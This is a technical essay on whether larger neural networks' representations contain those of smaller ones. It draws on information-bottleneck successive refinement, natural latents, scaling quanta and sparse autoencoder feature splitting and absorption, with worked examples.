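The three-symbol code passes, because a is exactly ½e + ¼f + ¼g, and b is ¼e + ¼f + ½g. Using these mixtures, we can recover the rough code by writing a with probability 2/3 after receiving e, 1/2 after f, and 1/3 after g, and b otherwise. The result has the same statistical relationship to X as the rough code, and we can produce it without looking at the source again.

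If refinement is possible, some pair of optimal codes passes the test. A pair that passes is a refinement if the detailed code's points are linearly independent, because then only one mixture of them can match a given rough point. This condition held in all of Charvin and colleagues' numerical examples. Equitz and Cover's three-valued source also fails the test, because no mixture of its detailed symbols can change the probability of the middle value.

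When both codes have two symbols, both segments pass through the original distribution of X, because it is the average of each code's points. One segment can contain the other only if they lie on the same line. If X has only two possible values, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the receiver's beliefs, so there is only one line. Charvin and colleagues prove that when Y also has two values, the optimal code uses the two ends of an interval that widens as the budget grows. Refinement therefore holds whenever X and Y are both binary.

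### When the optimal code gains a symbol

To see what happens with more values, Charvin and colleagues drew joint distributions of X and Y at random and computed optimal codes numerically. The standard algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the code and its predictions of Y to fit each other. It can stop at a code that no small change improves, even though a better code exists. To reduce this risk, they used reverse annealing, which starts with β so high that T is a copy of X, then lowers β in small steps and begins each search from the previous solution. Searching in the usual direction, from rough codes to detailed ones, sometimes led to worse codes.

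With three values of X, the codes followed a common pattern. At a budget of zero, every symbol leaves the receiver with the original distribution, so there is effectively one point in the triangle. As soon as the budget is positive, the point splits in two. The two points move apart, and at some critical budget one of them splits again, which gives the code a third symbol. With the full budget, the three points reach the corners.

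In most examples, refinement failed while the detailed code still had only two symbols. As the budget grew, the two points usually followed curved paths, so the segment between them changed direction and no longer contained the earlier points. The third symbol turns the segment into a triangle, which can cover the earlier paths. In one example the triangle covered them almost immediately after the split, because the paths were nearly straight. In another the paths were strongly curved, and the triangle had to grow much larger before it covered them. A third example had failures after the split that this account did not seem to explain.

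Whether one optimal code refines another can therefore depend on where their budgets fall relative to a split. A larger budget does not always make refinement less likely, since a much more detailed code can refine a rough one even when a slightly more detailed code does not.

### Measuring the loss

A test that only passes or fails treats a slight bend and a sharp turn alike. Charvin and colleagues therefore measure failure by unique information, the least information about X that the rough code must hold and the detailed code lack:

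UI(X : T₁ \ T₂) = the minimum of I(X; T₁ | T₂)

The minimum is over all joint distributions of X, T₁ and T₂ that agree with both codes. We need it because each optimisation determines how its own code depends on X, but not how the two codes depend on each other. Unique information is zero if and only if someone could produce the rough code from the detailed one.

The rough code in the table has about 0.007 bits of unique information about X, which the two-symbol detailed code lacks. This is roughly 2% of the 0.30 bits or so that the two codes hold together, but almost a fifth of the 0.036 bits that the rough code holds alone.

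The losses in the random examples were also small by the first of these measures. Charvin and colleagues divided unique information by I(X; T₁, T₂), the total information the two codes hold about the source, and looked for the pair of budgets that gave the largest ratio. This largest ratio ranged from 0.31% to 2.03% in the six examples they describe in detail and never exceeded 5.4% in any example they studied. The loss was typically one or two orders of magnitude smaller than the information processed. When the detailed code is much larger than the rough one, it accounts for most of the denominator, so these ratios do not show what fraction of the rough code survives.

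Unique information varied sharply with the budgets. It often peaked just before the detailed code gained a symbol and dropped just after. An earlier workshop paper, *Successive Refinement and Coarsening of the Information Bottleneck*, compares two examples with three values of X. Unique information never exceeded 0.00004 bits in the example where the points moved along nearly straight paths, but it reached 0.008 bits in the one where the paths were visibly curved.

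This is encouraging for the idea that detailed codes contain rough ones, but the evidence comes from tiny problems, the largest with 20 values of X and 10 of Y. Charvin and colleagues did not notice the ratio growing with the number of values, but they stress that the pattern may not hold in more complex settings. Their distributions were also random, whereas language is highly structured, which could make the losses smaller or larger.

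The computed losses also depend on which optimal codes the algorithm finds. If a budget has several optimal codes, another pair might nest better, so the computed loss is only an upper bound on the loss for the best pair. For the same reason, a failed hull test is strong evidence against refinement but not a proof. Charvin and colleagues conjecture that the optimal code is unique, apart from the names of its symbols, whenever each extra bit of budget yields strictly less information about Y than the one before. This was true of all their random examples. If the conjecture is right, two people who solved such a problem separately would find codes that nest whenever refinement is possible. In the animal example, each extra bit yields as much information about Y as the last, and the optimal code is far from unique. The class label in that example has a full bit of unique information relative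 to the habitat label.

By a classical theorem in statistics, refinement holds exactly when the detailed code supports decisions at least as good as the rough code does for every task that depends on X, including tasks unrelated to Y. So if refinement holds and a probe can read some property of the input from the rough code, another probe can read it at least as accurately from the detailed code. The theorem puts no limit on how complicated the second probe may have to be, so it concerns compatibility of information and not of units.

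### Codes with different targets

All of these results assume that the rough and detailed codes have the same target. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) allows the target to change and gives a simple example in which refinement fails.

Suppose X consists of two independent parts, A and B. The rough code's target is A and the detailed code's target is B. The eight animals fit this description, with A as the class and B as the habitat.

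An optimal code for A holds nothing about B. The information in any code T₁ splits into two parts:

I(X; T₁) = I(A; T₁) + I(B; T₁ | A)

If T₁ has to provide μ bits about A, the cheapest way is to make the second term zero, so that T₁ costs exactly μ bits. Since A and B are independent, it follows that T₁ reveals nothing about B. By the same argument, an optimal code T₂ for B reveals nothing about A. Therefore

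I(X; T₁ | T₂) ≥ I(A; T₁ | T₂) = I(A; T₁, T₂) − I(A; T₂) = I(A; T₁, T₂) ≥ I(A; T₁) = μ

The detailed code can't replace any of the rough code's information, and the unique information is all μ bits. For the animals, the detailed code gives the habitat in two bits and loses the entire one-bit class label. Allowing more bits would not help, because an optimal code for the habitat never uses more than the two it needs.

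Different targets do not always have this effect. Yang and colleagues also consider a fair coin X with two targets, each a corrupted copy of X. One target sometimes gives the wrong result, and the other is sometimes missing but otherwise correct. For both targets, an optimal code is a copy of X with random errors. If the code with the larger budget has fewer errors, adding more errors to it gives the other code, so refinement holds. The same is true of a Gaussian source whose targets are copies of it with different amounts of noise. Refinement between targets depends on whether their optimal codes keep the same aspects of the source, and in these examples the source has only one aspect to keep.

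A small model might be trained to predict web text and a large one mainly to write computer code. If both were optimal for their targets, the large model would keep the small model's information only where it also helped to predict code. It might lack information about the tone of a film review, for example. The large model could still retain some of this information by accident or because it had spare capacity, but its objective would give no reason to expect that. Failing to find the small model's features in the large one would then show that the two had different targets, not how size affects features.

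In the proposal for analog models, shared data and distillation bring the two models' targets closer together but do not ensure that the codes nest. Two codes can be optimal for the same target and have nothing in common, as with the class and habitat labels when the target is the animal's name.

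## What must be assumed before the theory applies to networks

The theorems on successive refinement compare optimal codes with known budgets. Nobody sets an information budget for a language model, and nobody has proved that training produces an optimal code. Even measuring how much information a network's activations contain is difficult.

### Size is not a rate

A model's parameter count measures how complicated the function from its input X to its representation T can be. It does not measure the representation's rate, I(X; T). A larger model could use its extra parameters to compute a longer summary of the input, a better summary of the same length, or a shorter one.

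The number of activations is not a useful limit either. An activation vector in the smaller Gemma 2 model has 2,304 numbers of 16 bits each, or 36,864 bits in total. A token from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 takes at most 18 bits, so a single vector has room for about 2,000 tokens. If the model keeps less than that, the reason is its training rather than a lack of space.

Training may not produce an optimal code. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, review a theory that ordinary training solves the bottleneck problem even though it doesn't explicitly optimize for it. In this theory, a network first gains information about the labels and then slowly loses irrelevant information about the input. Later experiments found the second phase in networks whose neurons level off at both high and low inputs, but not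 in networks with the more common ReLU neurons. The ReLU networks classified about as well, so good predictions don't imply a compressed representation.

### Networks that discard nothing

A more basic problem is that the Markov condition can hold for reasons that have nothing to do with what two networks learned. A network in normal use is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Let T₁ = f(X) be the small model's activations and T₂ = g(X) the large model's. If g never maps two inputs to the same activations, it has an inverse, and

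T₁ = f(X) = f(g⁻¹(T₂))

If the large model keeps all inputs distinct, the small model's activations are a function of the large model's. The Markov condition X → T₂ → T₁ then holds, and the unique information is zero. This argument does not depend on the training or size of either model, so it would also work if the large model had random weights. If the small model also keeps all inputs distinct, the condition holds in the other direction too, and each model "refines" the other.

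The rates are equally uninformative because they don't depend on the weights. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that I(X; T) in such a network equals the entropy of the input if the input is discrete, and is infinite if the input is continuous.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) treats each transformer layer as a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, so the difference between the activations for two prompts should be zero only for a negligible set of weights. The paper's guarantee that different prompts almost surely produce different activations applies to models of finite size after a finite number of training steps.

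An activation can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a network sorts the eight animals by habitat and has one activation, which is 1 for grassland, 2 for forest, 3 for cave and 4 for sea. Some quirk of the computation adds 0.001 for birds, so the zebra gets 1.000 and the ostrich 1.001. The habitat label contains no information about class, but the third decimal place of the activation fully determines it. Later layers may never respond to such a small difference.

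### Noise, rounding and limited decoders

Each of the three usual repairs ignores differences that are too small or too hard to use. The table shows each repair applied to the habitat network.

| What counts as information | Information about class (bits) |
|---|---|
| The exact activation | 1 |
| The activation plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 | About 0.00002 |
| The activation rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 0 |
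| The activation rounded to the nearest 0.001 | 1 |
| Whatever a linear probe can extract | Less than 0.000001 |

Adding noise turns the activations into a random code with a finite rate, so the refinement theorems apply again. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe networks with Gaussian noise added to every neuron's output, which perform about as well as deterministic ones and learn similar representations. In these networks, the information the activations carry about the input can fall during training, as the activations for inputs with the same label move closer together.

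But the result depends on the amount of noise. If we multiply a layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's incoming weights by 10, the model computes the same outputs, but the same noise now hides much less. Comparing two models therefore requires a rule for setting the noise in each.

Rounding, or quantisation, has a similar weakness, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. When researchers applied it to deterministic networks, the measured information rose and fell during training although the true value was constant. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy conclude that the rounded measure tracked how tightly the activations clustered. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that such estimates often give a geometric picture determined by the estimator. Clustering may still be worth measuring, but a claim that one model refines another then holds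 only at a chosen resolution.

The third repair limits the decoder instead of the activations. We choose a family of decoders, such as linear probes, and count only the information they can extract. For a property C of the input, this usable information is

(lowest cross-entropy when predicting C without T) − (lowest cross-entropy when a decoder in the family predicts C from T)

If the family includes every possible decoder, the result is the ordinary mutual information I(C; T). A smaller family can give far less. In the earlier animal example, units P and Q together determine the class, but a linear probe that outputs probabilities can do no better than assign 50% to every animal, so the usable information is zero. A probe that classified six of the eight animals correctly would lose more on its two mistakes than it gained on the other six.

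If the next layer has a unit that is on when exactly one of P and Q is on, a linear probe can read the full bit there. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. This makes usable information a good match for what interpretability tools can do, but the refinement theorems don't apply to it because they rely on the rules for mutual information. Experiments must therefore determine whether a given kind of probe can recover the small model's features from the large model.

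### How close language models come to the optimum

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used a soft form of quantisation to compare language models with the bottleneck optimum. The method scales each activation vector to length 1 and assigns it partly to each of a set of random directions, with more weight on the nearest ones. The spread of these assignments is used to estimate entropy. If the spread is much narrower for vectors with the same current token, the representation holds a lot of information about that token.

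In this way they estimated I(X; T), where X is the current token or a run of up to four tokens ending with it, and I(Y; T), where Y is the text that follows. They measured optimality by the ratio I(Y; T)/I(X; T), which equals 1 when all the information the model keeps about the preceding text is also information about what follows.

In OLMo2, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the output, then compressed their information about the input and approached the bound. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then oscillated and slowly drifted away from the bound. More of its information was about the current token and less was about the context than in the larger models.

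At the end of training, open models from several families clustered near the same point on the bound. Across 47 models, the optimality ratio correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (0.52), whereas I(Y; T) alone had almost no correlation with it (0.08).

The bound in these comparisons is the line I(X; T) = I(Y; T), which is simpler and looser than the true bottleneck curve. Using the line doesn't make models look closer to optimal than they are, because the true curve can't lie above it, so a model close to the line is at least as close to the curve. The estimates are a bigger concern. If a model's activations determine its prompt, the exact value of I(X; T) is constant, so the changes measured during training must be changes in how the activations cluster at the estimator's resolution. Conklin and colleagues present their numbers as useful for comparing models on the same data,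 not as the true entropies.

Even if we accept the estimates, they give little support to refinement. Only the smallest model fails to approach the optimum, but a comparison between small and large models needs both to be near it. The other models cluster at one point, so the larger ones don't appear to have larger budgets. On the line I(X; T) = I(Y; T), each extra bit about the input yields a full bit about the target. Optimal codes need not be unique there, as with the class and habitat labels when the target is the animal's name, so something else about training would have to make the large model's code extend the small one's.

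### Skills learned in order of frequency

One candidate is that all models learn the same things in the same order. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with more predictions than others. If we rank them by how often they are useful, the frequency of the kth skill follows a power law:

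pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

A well-trained network learns the most frequently useful skills first. If every skill needs C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about the first N/C skills, and its loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount proportional to (N/C)^−α.

Suppose that each skill needs a million parameters. A model with 100 million parameters learns skills 1 to 100, and a model with a billion learns skills 1 to 1,000. The larger model has all of the smaller model's skills and 900 rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues measured α ≈ 0.083 for the Pythia models. With that value, the thousandth skill is useful about a twelfth as often as the hundredth, and the larger model's excess loss is about 17% lower.

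They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency, although the order was less regular than in the experiments that varied the amount of data. The researchers suggest that a network's random starting weights may influence which tasks it learns. Small departures from the order would matter little in the example above, because a small model that learned skill 105 instead of skill 95 would still have only skills that the larger model also has.

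The evidence from language models is weaker. For most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than just one. This would happen if most predictions draw on many skills, but also if learning is simply gradual. To look for individual skills, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens for which the smallest Pythia model had similar gradients. They found many coherent groups, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence, but an analysis of one model can't show whether larger models have the same skills. They acknowledge the possibility that "scaling totally changes what networks learn, rather than simply adding additional quanta".

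Frequency is also unlikely to be the only influence on the order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a more general rule, in which a network gives priority to the skill with the highest value of

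(how often the skill is needed) / (how hard it is to learn, given the skills already present)

x⁸ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times. A skill needed in 4% of cases with difficulty 2 has priority over one needed in 10% of cases with difficulty 10. If a wider network reduces the second skill's difficulty to 4, the order reverses. Models of different sizes could then learn different skills first, though a large enough model would eventually learn both.

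Minniti and colleagues also found that the data can change how a network builds a skill. They trained networks on logical tasks in which a "child" task used the result of a "parent" task. When the child was 1.1 times as frequent as the parent, networks learned the parent first. When the same child tasks were five times as frequent as their parents, networks learned most of the children first, which suggests the networks found a direct route. Two models can therefore share a skill without sharing a circuit, so nested skills don't imply nested mechanisms. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their rule on large language models.

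### Broad distinctions first

Another possible mechanism concerns the geometry of representations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, build a matrix M, with a row and a column for each word, whose entries measure how often two words appear near each other relative to chance. Word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, in effect computes the eigenvectors of M and keeps the d with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector provides one coordinate for every word.

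An embedding with more dimensions keeps the leading eigenvectors of the smaller embedding and adds others, so its first coordinates are the same. In the best descriptions of a single Gaussian number, by contrast, adding cells moves the old boundaries.

Nava and Wyart also prove what the early coordinates represent. They assume that co-occurrence is positive and falls with the distance between two words in a tree of categories, and that the tree is symmetric. In one of their trees, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". They fit the co-occurrence of words at distance r with 1.967 × e^(−1.235r). For these seven words, that formula gives the following eigenvalues:

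| Coordinate | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | Nothing, since all seven words have the same sign |
| 2 | 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | Flower from tree, and bird from fish |
| 5 | 1.73 | General words from specific ones |

The last two eigenvalues are 1.20 and 1.06. A two-dimensional embedding separates plants from animals but gives "flower" and "tree" the same position. A four-dimensional embedding keeps both coordinates and adds the finer distinctions.

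The broad distinction comes first because it draws on more words. The plant–animal split involves two levels of the tree, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes its eigenvalues:

| | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|
| Middle level | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| Bottom level | 0.74 | 2.11 |

The top-left entry, 1.80, is also the eigenvalue for the flower–tree split. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue of a block in its top-left corner, so the broad split can't rank below the narrow one. The same argument works at every level of a deeper tree.

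This mechanism explains nesting in the information and in the space of directions, but not necessarily in individual coordinates. The third and fourth coordinates both have an eigenvalue of 1.80, so any rotation of the two is equally valid, and noise in real data can mix them.

Nava and Wyart report the same pattern in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token. This extends the finding, but only to the output layer of one model. The theory also describes a linear embedding whose coordinates don't interfere with one another. It gives no similar guarantee for features in superposition, where adding dimensions could change the best arrangement of all the directions.

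### Natural latents

Both mechanisms depend on details of training. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask which concepts any good predictor must be able to recover, whatever its internal design. Their "latents" are latent variables in the statistical sense, unobserved quantities that help explain observations, not the learned units of an SAE.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the two halves of a document. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies two conditions:

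- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable. It accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. We can measure it in any one region, and once we know it, the motion of molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about a distant region.

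Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each one's variable is a mediator. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The core of the proof shows that Bob's variable, B, determines Alice's variable, A. By redundancy, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal A, so A is independent of itself given B, which is possible only if A is constant once B is known.

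For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his variable, because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. He could also use X₂. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

The theorem tolerates some error. If Bob's variable leaves ε_med bits of dependence between X₁ and X₂, and the uncertainty about A given either observable alone is at most ε_red bits, then the uncertainty about A given B is at most

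ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the experiment. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The second batch almost always reveals the majority result of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

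### When the larger model predicts better

The theory assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but larger language models usually predict text better than smaller ones. The core of the proof only requires A to be redundant and B to be a mediator under a single distribution, which can be the real distribution of documents. If we can read the small model's variable from either half of a real document, and the large model's variable accounts for everything the halves share, then the large model's variable determines the small one's, even if the small model predicts poorly.

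The small model's variable may lose mediation. Suppose the small model represents only a document's language and treats the two halves as otherwise unrelated, while the large model represents both language and topic. The language is still redundant, so it is a function of the large model's variable, but that variable is not a function of the language. The large model keeps the distinction between languages and adds one between topics, as refinement requires.

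An appendix to *Natural Latents* also gives a bound based on how much the two models' predictions differ. Let Q be the small model's distribution and P the large model's, and suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is at most δ bits. Any condition of this kind that holds exactly under Q then holds under P with an error of at most δ. If the small model's variable is exactly redundant under Q and the large model's is an exact mediator under P, the uncertainty in translation is at most 2δ.

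This bound is useful when the two models' predictions are nearly identical, but it grows with the length of the text. If the large model's predictions are correct and its loss is 0.1 bits per token lower than the small model's, δ is 100 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. A document's language or topic contains only a few bits, so a bound of 200 bits guarantees nothing. It's better to test redundancy directly by checking how reliably each half of a real document reveals the small model's variable.

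Deterministic networks cause a problem here too. If B consists of all the large model's activations for the first half of a document, it determines that half completely. B is then trivially a mediator, and any redundant variable is a function of it. The theorem is more informative when B is a compressed summary, but even then it doesn't limit how complicated the function from B to A may be.

### Do better theories keep the old concepts?

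The history of physics gives a reason to doubt that better predictors generally extend the concepts of worse ones. Newton's theory has a single present moment throughout the universe and a gravitational force that acts instantly, but general relativity has neither. In ray optics, light travels along lines, and the theory predicts infinite brightness where many lines converge, as on the bright curve at the bottom of a coffee cup. Wave optics predicts finite brightness there, with fine fringes that no subdivision of the rays would produce.

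The concepts used at large scales can depend on choices that the small-scale theory does not settle. To define the entropy of a gas, for instance, a physicist has to decide which microscopic states to group together. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories that work at different scales. A model that predicts better might then replace a smaller model's concepts instead of dividing them more finely. Agreement between today's models might show only that they learned from similar human text.

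The best reply is that a new theory can abandon a concept and still determine the quantities that made the old theory successful. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by only 0.005%, and anyone with the relativistic description can compute the Newtonian value. At 90% of the speed of light, Newton's value is too low by more than half, so we have less reason to expect a better theory to preserve it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is limited in the same way, since it applies to variables that remain redundant in real data, not to every concept in the smaller model.

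The theory is also easier to apply to two language models trained on the same text than to two physical theories designed for different scales. The models predict the same tokens, and researchers can divide the text into the same X₁ and X₂ for both. This leaves less freedom in choosing the groupings, though a different division could still produce different natural latents.

This reply supports the compatibility of information, but much of the objection about units and function still holds. Someone with a complete description of a light wave can calculate where the rays would go, but won't find a ray among the wave's components. Likewise, the information in a larger model could determine a smaller model's feature without the larger model having a direction for it, and a probe or steering vector that relied on that direction would fail.

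## One model described with dictionaries of different sizes

The simplest place to look for nesting is in two SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations.

### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting". Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, including one active mainly on letters and another on digits. These two had similar effects on the model's predictions of the next token, except that the digit latent made further digits less likely. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so a "7" followed by an "8" would appear as the single token "78".

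The third latent was harder to explain. It responded strongly to "ICAg", the base64 encoding of three spaces. The researchers decoded its other examples and found that all of them were readable text, usually computer code.

This split is a refinement, like the animals' class-and-movement groups, because each of the three latents indicates both base64 and a particular kind of base64. If every split worked this way, a researcher could trace each latent in a large dictionary back to one parent in a small one.

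### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues looked for such relationships in eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which doubled in size from 768 latents to 98,304. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the SAEs grew, while the average number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44. They also compared two published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

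Their method, SAE stitching, copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. An SAE's output is a sum, so the copied latent adds a term. The error falls if the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If the smaller SAE already represents the same property, the sum contains it twice and the error rises. For example, if the activation is a single direction d of length 1 and the smaller SAE reconstructs it perfectly, a duplicate latent changes the output from d to 2d and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

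Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers instead matched each latent in the larger SAE to the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar direction. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They classed a latent as novel if its similarity to its best match was below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent if it was above. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, because latents below these values tended to reduce the error when added on their own.

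Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Random variation between training runs explains little of this, since 94% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 when the researchers compared SAEs of the same size. One of the unmatched latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

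A reconstruction latent can be added only if its counterparts are removed. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding the novel latents and swapping the others, they turned the dictionary of 768 latents into the one of 1,536, and continued in the same way up to 12,288. The swaps reduced the average number of active latents, so the larger dictionaries represented similar information with fewer latents.

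Novel latents fit the idea of refinement well, since they add detail that the smaller dictionary left out. Reconstruction latents fit it less neatly. Some linked groups contained one latent from the smaller dictionary and two narrower ones from the larger, as expected if the latents form a family tree with one parent each. But some latents in the larger dictionary closely resembled several in the smaller one, so they had more than one parent.

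### Nine coloured shapes

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how a latent can have two parents. Three colours and three shapes make nine objects. Suppose the activation for a blue square is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "blue" and one for "square", and the other objects follow the same pattern. The table compares two dictionaries for these activations.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
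|---|---|---|
| Meaning of each latent | One colour or one shape | One coloured shape |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per object | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Information about the object | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

If all nine objects are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The six-latent dictionary provides half of this as colour and half as shape, while the nine-latent dictionary provides all of it through one latent. We can compute either description from the other, so neither contains information that the other lacks.

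The sparsity penalty still favours the nine latents. The diagonal of a unit square has length √2, so a single "blue square" latent needs an activation of 1.41, while separate "blue" and "square" latents need 1 each, or 2 in total. Researchers call this feature composition. It uses up latents quickly, since ten colours and ten shapes would take 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones. A small dictionary may have no room for the combinations, which is one reason they appear as dictionaries grow.

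The nine-latent dictionary has no single "blue" latent. Specifying whether the object is blue takes 0.92 bits of information. The "blue square" latent alone provides 0.20 of those bits, and the three blue latents together provide all 0.92.

Composition also complicates stitching. The cosine similarity between "blue square" and "blue" is 1/√2, or 0.707, just above the GPT-2 threshold. Each combined latent is linked to a colour and a shape, and these links connect all fifteen latents into a single group that has to be swapped at once. If the objects also varied in size, a latent for "small blue square" would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each of its three parts. It would fall below the threshold and be labelled novel even though it adds no information. Adding it to the smaller dictionary would raise the error and show that the label was wrong, but the threshold is meant to avoid running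 that test for every latent. Some of the 657 novel latents could be combinations of this kind.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". For the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

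The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options described randomly chosen latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough.

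The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained only the encoder, the part that decides which meta-latents are active. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The meta-SAE had never received GPT-2's activations, so the larger dictionary's directions were enough to recover something close to the smaller dictionary. This resembles the Markov condition, but it concerns the directions in the dictionary, not which latents are active on a particular input.

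The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed for the "Einstein" latent do not fully account for it. The remainder could be noise, or could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

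### A general latent with exceptions

A latent can also keep the same direction in a larger dictionary but stop responding to some of the cases it used to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found examples among latents for the first letter of a word. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on most of the tested tokens that begin with S. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could detect its first letter. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

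The "short" latent carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When the researchers first took out the component along the probe's direction, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

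This is feature absorption, which happens because every occurrence of "short" begins with S. An SAE can therefore build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the general latent inactive. The table shows idealised activations before and after absorption.

| Word | "Starts with S", before | "Short", before | "Starts with S", after | "Short", after | Sum of both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
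| sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both arrangements reconstruct all three words perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent for "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of this kind, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general feature. In their toy experiment, the general feature appears in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average total activation is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. If training keeps every direction at length 1, as it does for many SAEs, the figure with absorption is about 0.27, still lower than without it.

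The last column shows that the general concept remains readable. A word begins with S if either latent is active, so together the two keep the information that the general latent has lost. But it is hard to know which latents to combine. Chanin and colleagues also found a harmless split, in which one latent covered words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another covered words beginning with a capital "L". Those two were easy to identify, and a probe that used both was much more accurate than one that used either alone. Absorption, by contrast, leaves exceptions that look arbitrary. A researcher who inspects the examples on which the general latent is most active will see words beginning with S and no sign that any are missing.

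Stitching would not reveal the exceptions either. In the toy experiment, the general latent's direction still matches the general feature perfectly after absorption, though the latent is inactive in a fifth of the cases where the feature is present. Comparing directions would therefore not detect the change. Comparing activations helps only a little, because the activations of a latent that misses a fifth of its cases still have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with those of the original.

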